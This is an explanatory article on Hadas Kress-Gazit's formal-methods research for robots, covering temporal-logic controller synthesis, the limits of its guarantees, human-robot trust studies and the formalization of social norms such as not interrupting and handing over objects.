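# Hadas Kress-Gazit on robot ethics, responsibility and trustworthy autonomy

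## Kress-Gazit's research, public talks and teaching

Hadas Kress-Gazit is a roboticist at Cornell University who works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a machine must do and proving that its controller does it. Her laboratory, the Verifiable Robotics group, has applied them to modular robots, soft robots, swarms and robots that interact with people. The work is relevant to robot ethics because judging whether a robot failed, or who is responsible for the failure, requires an exact account of what its makers wanted it to do.

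Kress-Gazit has no publicly recorded lecture, course or paper devoted to robot ethics. Much of the relevant work is co-authored, so it is not evidence of her personal opinions, and readers have to infer many of its ethical implications.

Kress-Gazit received her doctorate in electrical and systems engineering from the University of Pennsylvania in 2008 and joined Cornell in 2009, according to Verifiable Robotics' *People*, her laboratory's staff page. Before joining Cornell, she was a research scientist in Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, where she already worked on controllers that come with proofs. She became a full professor in October 2020. Two months later, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers elected her a fellow, Verifiable Robotics reported. She now holds a named professorship in Cornell's school of mechanical and aerospace engineering and is the engineering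 college's associate dean for diversity and academic affairs, according to NFM's *Keynote Speakers* (2026), the speaker list of a formal methods conference.

### From a task to a controller

The best single introduction to the method is *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018), a review article that distinguishes two uses of formal methods. Verification checks whether a finished system meets its requirements, while synthesis starts from the requirements and generates a controller that satisfies them by construction. Kress-Gazit works mainly on synthesis. According to the review, synthesis is useful because highly trained programmers still put complex robot behaviour together by hand, which is slow and error-prone, and then rely on extensive testing to find the mistakes.

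The review's running example is a robot that delivers mail in a building with a mail room, four offices, a lounge and a hallway. Suppose that the robot must bring a package from the mail room to office B, and must never carry a package into the lounge. To turn this into a specification, a precise statement of what a robot must and must not do, engineers usually write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The language starts from symbols that are true or false at each step, such as Carrying or Lounge, and adds operators. G ("always") in front of a statement means that the statement is true at every step. F ("eventually") means that it is true at some step. Kress-Gazit and her co-authors print a box and a diamond for these two operators, but the letters are the other common convention. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the task becomes two lines:

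G ¬(Carrying ∧ Lounge)

F (Deliver ∧ OfficeB)

The first line is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Here, the robot must not be in the lounge with a package at any step. The second is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. The specification needs both because a robot could satisfy the first line by never leaving the mail room, or satisfy the second while carrying a package through the lounge as a short cut.

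A synthesis program takes in the specification and a model of the robot. For the mail robot, the model records which rooms are adjacent (from office A, the robot can only stay put or enter the hallway) and that the robot can deliver only what it has picked up. Some methods also take a starting position, a model of the surroundings or a quantity to minimize. The program produces either a controller or a proof that no controller can meet the specification.

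For these two lines, the answer is a proof of impossibility. Nothing in them rules out a world in which no package ever arrives, and in that world the robot can never deliver one. Engineers call such a specification unrealizable: no controller can satisfy it against every behaviour of the surroundings that the assumptions allow. An assumption is a stated condition on people or surroundings that must hold for a guarantee to apply, and so far the task has none. Adding the assumption that a package will eventually turn up, with ⇒ for "if ... then", gives:

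F SensePackage ⇒ [G ¬(Carrying ∧ Lounge) ∧ F (Deliver ∧ OfficeB)]

With the resulting controller, the robot waits in the mail room until its sensor detects a package, then picks it up, goes through the hallway and delivers it to office B. The program also produces a proof that the modelled robot meets its specification whenever the assumptions hold.

This is a reactive controller, because what the robot does depends on what it senses. Simpler kinds of synthesis compute one fixed sequence of actions for surroundings that do not change, or compute a new sequence each time the forecast changes. Reactive synthesis has to find a strategy that works for every behaviour of the surroundings that the model allows, and it typically treats those surroundings as uncertain or even hostile. The strategy must work even if the people in the building make the robot's task as hard as the assumptions permit.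 Finding such a strategy for the full temporal logic takes too much computation to be practical, so researchers often use a restricted part of it called GR(1), which is built around the same if-then form as the mail example.

### How far a guarantee reaches

In logic, an "if ... then" statement counts as true whenever its first half, here the assumptions, is false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues acknowledge the result: when the surroundings break an assumption, there is no guarantee about what the robot does. One of their sample assumptions is that the robot will never sense a package while it is in the lounge. If somebody leaves a parcel on the lounge table and the robot senses it, the whole formula is satisfied no matter what happens next. The robot may still behave well, but the proof no longer rules anything out, including carrying mail into the lounge. A reader judging a proof should therefore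 check its assumptions first.

There is also a gap between the model and the physical robot, because synthesis works on symbols that somebody has to tie to the physical world. In the mail example, a classifier or another perception program reduces a camera's output to a statement such as "person detected", which it sets to true or false. If the classifier misses a person standing in the hallway, the controller acts as if the hallway were empty, even though the proof about the symbols remains valid. The review treats perception as outside its scope, but it states that correctness holds at the level of the model and that this "does not mean that a robot will never fail".

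Movement raises the same difficulty. A step from "hallway" to "office B" is a single arrow in the model, but the real robot must steer, brake and fit through the door. Some methods divide the space into cells and, for each permitted crossing, construct a steering rule that drives the robot across from anywhere in the cell. The proof then also holds for the robot's motion, to the extent that the equations describe the robot correctly. Other methods use a motion planner, which searches for a path as needed. These handle complicated robots better but give weaker guarantees or none.

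The specification can also be wrong because, according to the review, people write specifications and people make mistakes. Some specifications contradict themselves, and others are so loosely worded that a controller can satisfy them by doing nothing. Synthesis tools can detect many such faults and, when a task is impossible, can help explain why. No tool can detect that a consistent, achievable specification describes the wrong behavior. If the lounge rule should have covered office D as well, the robot will carry packages into office D even though its controller has been proven to meet the specification.

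In plain temporal logic, F also sets no deadline, so a delivery would satisfy it however late it came, and the verdict is only ever yes or no. The review covers two families of logic that can express more. Probabilistic logics allow requirements such as reaching office B with a probability of at least 0.95. Signal temporal logic works with measured quantities and clock time, and it yields a score as well as a verdict. For example, a rule might require the robot to stay more than one metre from any person for the next 60 seconds. The score is the smallest value of the distance minus one metre during that minute. A closest approach of 1.4 metres gives a score of +0.4, meaning the robot kept the rule with 0.4 metres to spare, while 0.7 metres gives −0.3, meaning it came 0.3 metres too close.

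Kress-Gazit has since used signal temporal logic on the perception problem. In the abstract of a talk called *When and why will my robot fail?*, she starts from the premise that perception is never perfect and asks which errors will make a robot fail. The method she describes checks a robot's behaviour against a specification when its sensors are noisy. It estimates the probability of failure and produces examples of different ways the robot could fail. Such an estimate is probably more useful to anyone deciding whether to put a robot near people than a proof that assumes the sensors are accurate.

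### Talks from the 2010s to 2026

The talk abstracts are the closest thing to a record of how Kress-Gazit presents this work in her own name. They are short and partly meant to attract an audience, so little can be concluded from them.

Kress-Gazit gave an early talk at the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute in 2012 or soon after, when she was an assistant professor. She asked why robots do not yet fetch coffee or find lost keys, and answered that they are hard to program and harder to verify. Before every home can have a robot, she wrote, people must be able to interact with robots easily, and "robots must always do as they are told".

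She used the same words in the abstract for *High-level verifiable robotics*, a seminar at Caltech on April 25, 2016, but made a more pointed argument. Her example was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a robot contest run by a US military research agency, where even the best machines took almost an hour to do tasks that a person can do in five minutes. Kress-Gazit blamed this mostly on the human operators, who were steering nearly every action through the robot's cameras, and noted that some of the robots' falls were attributed to operator error. She concluded that verifiable autonomy is a key factor if robots are to have a place in society. Her argument conflicts with a common intuition in robot ethics that a person at the controls makes a robot safer. But it is about performance, and she doesn't say in the abstract who should answer for an autonomous robot's mistakes.

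"Do as they are told" fairly summarizes what synthesis delivers, but it is incomplete as an ethical standard because an obedient robot's behaviour is only as good as its instructions. The later abstracts refer to guarantees and feedback instead of repeating the phrase. For her talk *Formal Synthesis for Robots* at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute on January 24, 2020, Kress-Gazit promised to show how formal methods can help to design robots, explain and guarantee their behaviour, and identify skills that they lack. Her examples included robots interacting with people. She gave a talk of the same title in the University of Washington's robotics colloquium on May 7, 2021. The course directory Class Central lists guarantees, explanations and human-robot interaction among the subjects of the hour-long YouTube recording.

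The abstract for Kress-Gazit's March 9 talk at Georgia Tech's *IRIM Seminar* (2022) is almost the same, but it has "feedback about things that might go wrong" in place of explanation. This change suggests that explanation, in these talks, means telling a user how a robot might fail or what it cannot do, rather than giving moral reasons for an action. None of the three abstracts mentions ethics.

Kress-Gazit's talks have focused on machine learning since 2024. She was giving one called "Formal Methods for Robotics in the Age of Big Data" by October 11, 2024, when the University of Toronto's *Robotics Institute Seminar Series* (2024) offered it as a YouTube livestream. She gave it again at Princeton on March 7, 2025, at Carnegie Mellon on March 20, 2026 and at Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) on April 15, 2026. In the abstract in WPI's *Robotics Engineering Distinguished Speaker Series*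 (2026), she asks what role formal methods "can, and should," play now that so much of robotics relies on learned models, which is a question about research strategy more than morals.

The version for NFM, also in 2026, comes closer to an ethical claim. She writes that robots are physical machines that are difficult to model, "yet we need to guarantee they will be safe", and that using data and generative AI to control them makes verification even harder. She does not say to whom the guarantee is owed or what should happen when nobody can give one. The schedule in LAFR Workshop's *Workshop Scope* lists her as speaking in Pittsburgh on September 27, 2026, on "Monitoring for Robot Foundation Models", the large learned models that increasingly control robots. Monitoring usually means checking a system while it runs, which is a more modest aim than proving in advance that a controller is correct,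 and perhaps a more realistic one when the controller is a huge neural network.

Kress-Gazit was one of four discussion leads at a US National Science Foundation workshop on safe AI in Philadelphia on February 26, 2025, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). The main text on trust between people and robots is *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, an article by Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues.

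### Courses and public positions

Some information about two of Kress-Gazit's Cornell courses is public. Autonomous Mobile Robots covers sensing, localization (how a robot works out where it is), mapping, motion planning, collision avoidance and the control of several robots at once. The listed topics do not include ethics. Students have programmed the standard algorithms from scratch each week and finished with a competition in which a simulated robot must find its own position and then reach as many waypoints as it can. Mechatronics covers building devices from motors, circuits and sensors, and normally ends in a class-wide robot contest. Verifiable Robotics reported in January 2021 that students had instead built projects of their own design at home during the pandemic. The report does not mention ethics either, but it is a news item rather than a syllabus.

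Cornell's course Fast Robots includes ethics lectures on who is responsible when a robot fails, but those lectures are Kirstin Petersen's, not Kress-Gazit's.

There is little evidence of Kress-Gazit's views outside her university work. Her profile page on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, has a short biography and no articles. Her name is not among the published signatures on *No Justice, No Robots*, an open letter in which robotics researchers refused to work with police forces on robots or AI and called for public consent before police acquire robots. Several Cornell students signed it. Her absence is very weak evidence of her views, since most roboticists did not sign.

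Kress-Gazit had some part in formal debates on the future of robotics research, held at a workshop at ICRA 2019, a large robotics conference. She co-wrote the workshop's published report, *Where Do We Go From Here?* (Clement, Peretroukhin and colleagues, 2019), with thirteen others, but this doesn't show whether she took a side in the debates. Several of the people involved later argued in *The future of robotics research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues) that roboticists must grapple with the many effects of their work and that major conferences should hold such debates regularly.

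## What makes a robot worthy of trust

In an invented example, engineers have proved that a delivery robot always stops at least 0.3 metres from a person, but a woman who works in the building feels safe only when it is at least 1.2 metres away. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the robot will not touch her. But if it stops 0.3 metres away, as the engineers' rule allows, she will not perceive it as safe even though it is.

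Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot, which is separate from feeling comfortable around it. Someone may dislike how close a robot comes and still give it her mail every morning, while a colleague who is comfortable beside it would never let it carry anything confidential. Trustworthiness is the robot's actual fitness for the task that people rely on it to do.

Kress-Gazit and fourteen co-authors discuss these matters in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, published in Communications of the ACM in September 2021. She is the first author, but the views are joint. The article grew out of a week-long seminar in February 2019 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Kress-Gazit organised the seminar with Rachid Alami, Kerstin Eder and Guy Hoffman, and Dagstuhl's web page for it, *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction*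 (2019), lists 36 participants. The organisers complained that verification researchers had paid little attention to the people around a robot, while human-robot interaction researchers had modelled people without offering any guarantees.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that a robot must be perceived as safe as well as be safe, and that this "may require a considerable safety margin". Later experiments give an idea of its size. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) seated 41 people one at a time and had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk straight towards them at 0.4 metres per second. Each person pressed a button to stop the robot at the closest distance that still felt comfortable. On average, the robot stopped 0.62 to 0.66 metres away with its arms down, and about 0.98 metres away with its arms stretched out in front. These distances run from the robot's centre to the middle of the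 chair, so the length of the arms accounts for part of the difference.

Keeping a wide margin limits what a robot can do, since one that stays well over a metre away cannot hand anybody a cup. Kress-Gazit and colleagues similarly note that the safest way for a self-driving car to merge onto a highway is to wait until no other vehicle is near, which is unreasonable on a busy road. Sometimes a robot can come closer if it changes its behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated from their data that a robot with outstretched arms should stop 1.47 metres away to keep the share of people who intervene to no more than 20%. If it lowered its arms there, it could continue to 1.10 metres within the same limit. They have not tested this manoeuvre with people.

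### Four ways of gaining confidence in a robot

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe four techniques, from the most exhaustive to the least. All four need a specification, and the less exhaustive ones can generally handle more complex and realistic systems.

Synthesis, the method that generated the mail robot's controller, needs the most computation and the coarsest model. The model might represent the hallway as a few zones and the woman in it as a symbol for "person near". Synthesis cannot show that these zones and symbols capture what matters about her.

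Verification at design time takes two main forms. Model checking explores every state the modelled system can reach, while theorem proving derives the required property from axioms. When the property fails, a model checker can produce a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. For instance, it might find that if somebody backs out of a doorway while the robot is at full speed, the robot stops only 0.2 metres from that person. Engineers can then slow the robot near doorways and check again. Verification still requires heavy computation and, like synthesis, cannot show that real people or brakes behave as the model predicts.

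A runtime monitor can shut the robot down or switch it to a safe mode as soon as its behaviour departs from the specification. This is the least invasive way to add formal methods to a robot because it leaves the design unchanged. But a monitor only checks what happens, so it cannot show that the robot will behave well in future. It can also react too late. If the alarm goes off 0.3 metres from an obstacle, the robot has no room to brake, so engineers must set the threshold further out.

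Testing can be used on the most complex systems and in the most realistic conditions, but it gives no guarantee. A thousand simulated encounters without a collision do not rule out a collision in the next one. Simulated tests are faster and take less effort than physical ones, and engineers can measure coverage, or how varied the tests are. Testing can also support the other techniques. Model-based testing checks whether a system conforms to its formal model, because a proof about the model is of little use if the system doesn't match it.

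Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that in practice engineers need a combination of methods. They think it unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system by any means, because physical systems are uncertain, people have their own characteristics and behaviour, and robots and people affect each other. They give aircraft control as an example of a system that does come with guarantees. Engineers defined the aircraft's modes themselves and can prove that it is never in take-off and landing mode at once, but they have no such list of modes for a person walking down a hallway.

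They propose stating the assumptions about people explicitly. If a proof assumes that nobody approaches faster than two metres per second, a hospital manager can see that it does not cover a running child, and engineers can plan what the robot should do in that case. Newer work has the same limitation. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that use injury data to limit contact force, but notes that the guarantees depend on the contact and injury models. For example, a force limit that suits a healthy adult's arm does not show that the robot is safe near a premature infant's head.

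### How far the robot should trust the person

When a person and a robot share control, Kress-Gazit and colleagues consider it equally important to ask how far the robot can trust the person. One of their examples is a rehabilitation robot that helps a patient move. The robot may have to keep the patient upright, but it should also help as little as possible, because too much help reduces the benefit of the therapy. A specification that contains only the safety property G Upright would allow the robot to carry the patient's full weight at every step, which would prevent falls but give the patient little exercise.

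The specification therefore needs a rule for when to step in. According to Kress-Gazit and colleagues, that depends on whether the patient can actually perform the movement and on the patient's current state, such as fatigue. They think such notions go beyond the usual safety and liveness properties and need new formal languages. A crude version is nevertheless easy to write. With an invented threshold of a 2% risk of falling within the next second, it would be:

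G (FallRisk > 0.02 ⇒ Assist)

G (FallRisk ≤ 0.02 ⇒ ¬Assist)

Estimating the risk is the hard part. If the robot underestimates the patient's ability, it will help too much, and if it overestimates it, the patient may fall before the robot reacts. Setting the threshold is also a value judgement about how much danger to accept for the sake of recovery, which a therapist and a patient can make but a synthesis program cannot.

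"Trust" here means an estimate that the robot can act on, which is much less than people usually mean by the word. In an interview for Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, proposes building the estimate from past interactions, including successes, failures and the user's preferences. If the patient took forty steady steps, the robot would have a reason to help less. But the patient may be exhausted by evening, or much stronger two months later, so relying on an old record can lead the robot to help too little or too much.

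### People who change and people who differ

People grow less cautious as they get used to a machine. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention operators who cut corners and leave less room around obstacles. A robot's good record can therefore lead people to break the assumptions behind its guarantee. The proof for the delivery robot might assume that nobody steps directly into its path. New employees keep clear of it, but after three months of flawless stops they start cutting in front of it. The robot hasn't changed, but the proof no longer covers what happens in the hallway. Kress-Gazit and colleagues call for monitors that detect such changes and for research on how robots and people keep adapting to each other, and they present both as open problems.

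Short experiments provide little evidence about this kind of adaptation. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk past a robot five times each and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The average was 3.84 on the first pass and 3.81 on the fifth. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, studied 61 people in a simulated medical evacuation and concluded that those the robot carried felt less safe on repeat trials. They based this on a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 in an index that combines distance and speed with a parameter fitted to each person's ratings. But the same participants' average safety rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, so it is unclear whether they came to feel more or less safe.

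Both experiments used consecutive trials, but carelessness probably takes weeks or months to develop. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case is the user who overtrusts a robot after many routine handovers, and that single-session studies cannot detect it.

Modeling people is also difficult because there is no typical human. Engineers can reasonably use one model for every robot of a given type, but people differ in background, age and ability. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask whether a simple general model might be enough for some purposes, such as detecting sleepiness from a driver's eyes. For other purposes the robot would need a model of the individual, which complicates both the model and any proof about it.

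One practical compromise is to set the robot's stopping distance at a percentile of people's preferences. Gao and colleagues found that stopping at 0.88 metres with the arms down would satisfy 80% of their participants, while the other 20% would want the robot to stop sooner. A robot can use that figure without any information about the person in front of it. However, the participants came from a university community and were 25 years old on average, so the figure may be wrong for a hospital ward. Pandey and colleagues suggest sorting people into a few types. They found four groups among the people the robot carried and five among bystanders, but five of those nine groups had four members or fewer, so the types may not reappear in a larger sample.

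Such compromises are easier to accept for comfort than for physical safety. It is a nuisance if a delivery robot comes closer than one person in five would like, but a rehabilitation robot that misjudges the balance of one patient in five is dangerous.

### Misplaced trust

A critic could object that trust is partly psychological, so no proof about a robot can settle whether people will or should trust it. In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) describe trust as a personal state that depends on emotion, past experience and the tendency to see human traits in objects. A user may distrust a robot that meets every technical standard, or trust one that does not. Kress-Gazit and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that a person will trust a robot to react safely only if it "obviously and demonstrably does so", which looks too hopeful as a description of how people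 behave.

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search for marked cubes with a robot dog controlled by a hidden researcher. The dog was either good or bad at finding the right cubes, and either attentive or indifferent to its partner. An attentive dog followed the student around and did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube. Afterwards the students solved nine puzzles, with the dog recommending an answer to each and getting five wrong. Students who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog reported about as much trust in its abilities as those who had worked with a competent one, and followed its wrong answers about as often. Trust was much lower when the dog was both incompetent and indifferent. The difference between the attentive and indifferent incompetent dogs was clear in the questionnaire but only borderline in how often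 students followed wrong answers, and the groups averaged twenty people.

For *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot telling its user to take medicine at 4 p.m., when the user remembered 5 p.m. Asked to imagine themselves as the user, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. Many followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or thought somebody had changed its settings, and a fuller explanation from the robot made no significant difference to the choice. The study is limited as evidence of overtrust because nobody took any medicine, and 63 participants thought the user had probably made the mistake, in which case following the robot was sensible.

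People can also trust a robot too little. In interviews by Manor and colleagues, about 30% of the students who had worked with a competent robot dog were hesitant about it, and one said they had to double-check its performance. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, as few as two errors made people less willing to give the robot work again. Expressive apologies improved their feelings about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. Two errors are too few to show how often the robot fails in general, so they can't establish whether that caution was excessive.

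The best reply to the objection is that engineers should aim at trustworthiness. Carli and Najjar point out that trustworthiness is a property of the robot, so engineers can design for it and measure it regardless of how users feel. They add that raising trust for its own sake risks manipulating people, and recommend asking how much trust a given task requires. By that standard, Manor and colleagues make a troubling suggestion that a warehouse robot arm could lean, gaze and make cheerful gestures to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. The gestures would not change the error rate and might make the worker less likely to notice a mistake.

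The reply is sound but incomplete, because a trustworthy robot can still hurt someone who relies on it for the wrong thing. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user who sees a robot grasp objects reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely. Formal guarantees can lead to the same mistake, since a user may hear that somebody has proved the robot safe but not what the proof assumes. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. They also consider too much trust a worse error than too little, because it can lead to unexpected physical contact, whereas too little leaves a useful robot idle.

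## Writing social norms as formal specifications

A self-driving car that waits for an empty highway before merging satisfies G ¬Collision, but on a busy road it may never merge. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore argue that "no collisions" is not enough as a specification. Adding the liveness property F Merged helps little because it sets no deadline. In signal temporal logic, F[0,30] Merged requires the car to merge within 30 seconds.

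A car could still satisfy both rules by forcing its way into a small gap and making the driver behind it brake hard. And if no driver ever leaves a gap, no controller can meet the deadline, so the specification also needs an assumption about how other drivers behave. The rules lack a social norm, a shared expectation about conduct, which somebody has to write down before a synthesis program can use it.

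### States and failures

Positions and speeds are enough to specify some norms, such as keeping to the speed limit and staying a safe distance from other cars. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that they are not enough to specify cultural norms or a rule against helping a patient too much. The researchers want models that include more than physical states but that algorithms can still handle. Each new true-or-false symbol doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten symbols give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

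Kress-Gazit and colleagues also ask what should count as a failure. A robot that comes a little too close to somebody makes a small mistake that may not matter, but if it drops an object it is carrying with a person, it could damage their cooperation for a long time. They propose measuring social failures or putting them in a partial order, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Engineers could then agree that dropping a table is worse than standing too close without deciding whether standing too close is worse than interrupting. A robot that cannot satisfy every rule could use the ranking to fail gracefully, by committing the lesser failure.

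### One norm in symbols

Not interrupting a speaker is one of the norms that Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention, and others had already formalized it. In 2018, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, in *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions*, wrote it in temporal logic in essentially this form:

G (PersonSpeaking ⇒ ¬RobotSpeaks)

Porfirio and colleagues use PersonSpeaking to mean that the person has the floor, even while pausing to find a word. If engineers instead make the symbol true only when a microphone detects speech, it becomes false during the pause, and the robot can interrupt while still satisfying the formula.

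Now suppose that the robot must also warn people of danger at once:

G (Danger ⇒ RobotSpeaks)

If a shelf starts to tip over while a visitor is talking, the robot must both speak and stay silent. Each rule is achievable alone, but together they are unrealizable, because no assumption rules out danger during a conversation. A synthesis tool can report the conflict but has no basis for resolving it. An engineer might add an exception to the first rule:

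G ((PersonSpeaking ∧ ¬Danger) ⇒ ¬RobotSpeaks)

This repair puts any danger, however slight, above courtesy. If a wet floor at the far end of the corridor counts as a danger, the robot will interrupt a doctor who is giving a patient a diagnosis. The repair also allows any speech during danger, so the robot could satisfy both rules by talking about the weather as the shelf falls. The specification needs a separate symbol for warnings to prevent this.

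The engineer could also have made the robot flash a light instead of speaking, or wait a few seconds for a pause. Another option was to add the assumption that danger never arises while somebody is talking. The program would then produce a controller with a valid proof, but the guarantee would not hold in the situation that caused the conflict. Whoever edits the specification makes this choice, and the doctor, the patient and the visitor may never hear of it.

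Porfirio and colleagues built RoVer, a design tool that leaves one such choice to the designer. Their delivery robot should look at a package while handing it over, but glance from side to side while speaking. It cannot do both if it speaks during the handover, so RoVer prompts the designer to choose which behaviour takes priority. In a test with nine students, the five who received automatic feedback judged the errors in their designs more accurately than the other four, but were not significantly faster at fixing them. The researchers supplied the norms, so the test did not measure how well designers choose them.

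That choice is difficult because norms vary from place to place, and a single formula for a whole hospital would be wrong for some units. Porfirio and colleagues cite a study of a hospital delivery robot whose attempts to get attention seemed "disruptive" to staff on a unit where interruptions were unwelcome and "friendly" to staff on a unit where they were acceptable.

### Handing over an object

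Kress-Gazit published two early studies of such rules with Guy Hoffman, a Cornell researcher in human-robot interaction, and others in 2019. In one of them, Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, divided a handover into phases and set a time limit for each. When the robot is the receiver, it reaches for the object, grasps it and takes it away. Leaving out the angle of the gripper, the rule for reaching towards a person's hand is:

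G (¬RobotHasObject ⇒ F[0,3] (GripperToHand < 0.01))

Whenever the robot does not have the object, it must bring its gripper within one centimetre of the person's hand in the next three seconds. This is a "proactive" robot, which starts moving before the person is ready. A "reactive" one has an extra condition, that the hand has entered a handover zone around the robot:

G ((¬RobotHasObject ∧ HandInZone) ⇒ F[0,3] (GripperToHand < 0.01))

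The difference is partly a matter of politeness. A proactive robot may save the person time, while a reactive one may keep the person waiting but spend less time idle. The longer formula does not forbid the robot from reaching early. The robot holds back because its controller also minimizes its movement. If people dislike a robot that reaches early, the specification needs a separate rule against it.

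Kshirsagar and colleagues tested the reaching phase only in simulation. They used 72 recordings of people handing objects to each other and calculated how often the controller could find a motion that met the time limit. With the robot's speed capped at 1 metre per second, it succeeded for 14.3% of the recordings with a limit of one second, 91.4% with two and all of them with three. With the cap at 0.5 metres per second, it succeeded for 2.9% with two seconds, 82.9% with three and 97.1% with four. A factory manager could use such figures to see that halving the speed, perhaps for the workers' comfort, adds about a second to each handover.

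The guarantee holds only as long as the person's behaviour allows the robot to meet the time limit; otherwise the robot stops. The study had no live participants or physical robot. The formulas did not cover obstacles or collisions between parts of the robot. The simulations ignored the gripper's angle, which would matter a great deal if the object were a knife.

*Timing-Specified Controllers with Feedback for Human-Robot Handovers* (Kshirsagar, Ravi and colleagues, 2022) reports two physical experiments with 30 people each, in which a robot arm handed over mock vaccine vials. Each type of vial had a shortest and a longest permitted handover time, such as one to four seconds. Participants set the robot's timing, and the controller alerted them when it could not meet their settings. One version, which waited for a set time and then moved quickly to the hand, led to fewer failures and a better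 experience than a standard controller. Another version, designed for smooth motion, led to more failures than the standard one. Both versions had intuitive settings and feedback, so those features alone were not enough to reduce failures. Neither version used temporal logic, so the experiments did not test the 2019 formulas directly.

### Walking beside a person

The other 2019 study was about a robot that walks beside somebody, for instance to carry a hospital patient's oxygen tank. Campos, Pacheck and colleagues, in *SMT-Based Control and Feedback for Social Navigation*, used satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a technique in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a set of logical and mathematical constraints, or reports that none exist. Their main constraints were:

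MinDistance < DistanceToPerson < MaxDistance

DistanceToWall > MinWallDistance

Speed < MaxSpeed and TurningRate < MaxTurningRate

|SpeedDifference| ≤ SpeedTolerance and |HeadingDifference| ≤ HeadingTolerance

The minimum distance prevents collisions, and the maximum keeps the robot close enough to count as walking with the person. At every step, the solver predicts where the person will be next, assuming they keep the same speed and direction, and looks for a movement that satisfies every constraint. This takes about 0.02 seconds.

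If there is no such movement, the solver tries again, allowing one constraint to be broken. If breaking it would bring the robot too close to the person or a wall, the robot stops. If the robot would fall too far behind, it carries on and gives a warning. If it cannot match the person's pace or keep to its speed limits, it gives a warning and continues its previous motion as long as it will not hit an obstacle. If it would have to break two or more constraints, it stops. This is a crude ranking of failures of the kind that the 2021 article called for, with safety above companionship. But two minor failures, such as lagging behind while walking at the wrong pace, are enough to stop the robot, which then lags further.

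Campos and colleagues compared this controller, in tests with a simulated person, with one that scores possible next positions and picks the best. Both controllers worked well on a simple map. On a more complex one, the scoring controller predicted that the person would walk off the map, and the robot stopped. The SMT controller managed both maps without retuning. But when the simulated person carelessly cornered the robot, it stopped and the person walked on without it. The robot recovered only when it could say what was wrong and the person made room.

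The researchers programmed the simulated person to always respond to the feedback, but a real patient might not hear the warning or might be unable to move aside. The safety guarantee also depends on the prediction being right, because a person who suddenly swerves can walk into a robot even if it has stopped. In *Follow my Advice*, Schuppe, Torre and colleagues later addressed this dependence on human behaviour by calculating the weakest assumptions about a person's behaviour that suffice for the robot's task and turning them into advice for that person.

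### When people meet the rules

*Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023), which Kress-Gazit and Hoffman co-wrote, tested synthesized rules on real people, though still in a virtual building. Twenty participants had three minutes to escape from a smoky school and could earn money by collecting items on the way. A "nudging" robot kept heading for the exit, while a "waiting" robot stayed near the participant until told to leave.

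The first version of the waiting robot had to remain within a certain range of the person at all times, which amounts to G Near. If the person outran it, it had already broken the rule, so it stopped, just when it should have caught up. The researchers replaced the rule with one that allows recovery:

G (¬Near ⇒ F[0,60] Near)

Whenever the robot is out of range, it must return within 60 seconds. In an earlier round with 30 participants, people could not tell the two robots apart once the evacuation had begun, although the robots had different specifications. The researchers changed the distances and time limits until the difference was noticeable.

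Even then, 11 of the 20 participants complained that the waiting robot blocked their way or trapped them as they left a room. The robot had to stay within four units of the person and at least one unit away, in corridors 5.5 units wide. Its specification didn't require it to keep doorways clear, so it could block one without breaking any rule. Some participants discovered that they could make it back away by stepping closer, because it had to keep its distance.

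The better rule also depended on the person's experience. In their first attempt, when only 10% escaped in time, participants found the nudging robot more helpful and easier to use. In the second, when 85% escaped, they liked the waiting robot as much or slightly more. The study involved only twenty people and no physical danger, so it is weak evidence about real fires, but it suggests that a single fixed rule about who leads would suit some people badly.

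### Is good conduct a technical puzzle?

Another formula could be a simple technical fix for the blocked doorways, but some robot ethicists would say that this misses the larger difficulty. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), Arnold and Scheutz wrote that the question of what a robot should do involves human interests and conflicts throughout, and that finding good answers is "not a technical puzzle but an ongoing, adaptive project".

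In one of their scenarios, a child makes a mistake in a clapping game with a home robot and pushes it in frustration. A parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, shows a game on its screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. The robot has broken no obvious rule, but it may have undermined the parent. Its designers have also made it play the company's jingle when somebody touches it and looks happy. Before engineers could specify the right behaviour, somebody would have to decide how much weight to give the wishes of the child, the parent and the company. Arnold and Scheutz raise the same problem for a care robot, which might be working for the patient, the relatives who bought it or a medical provider.

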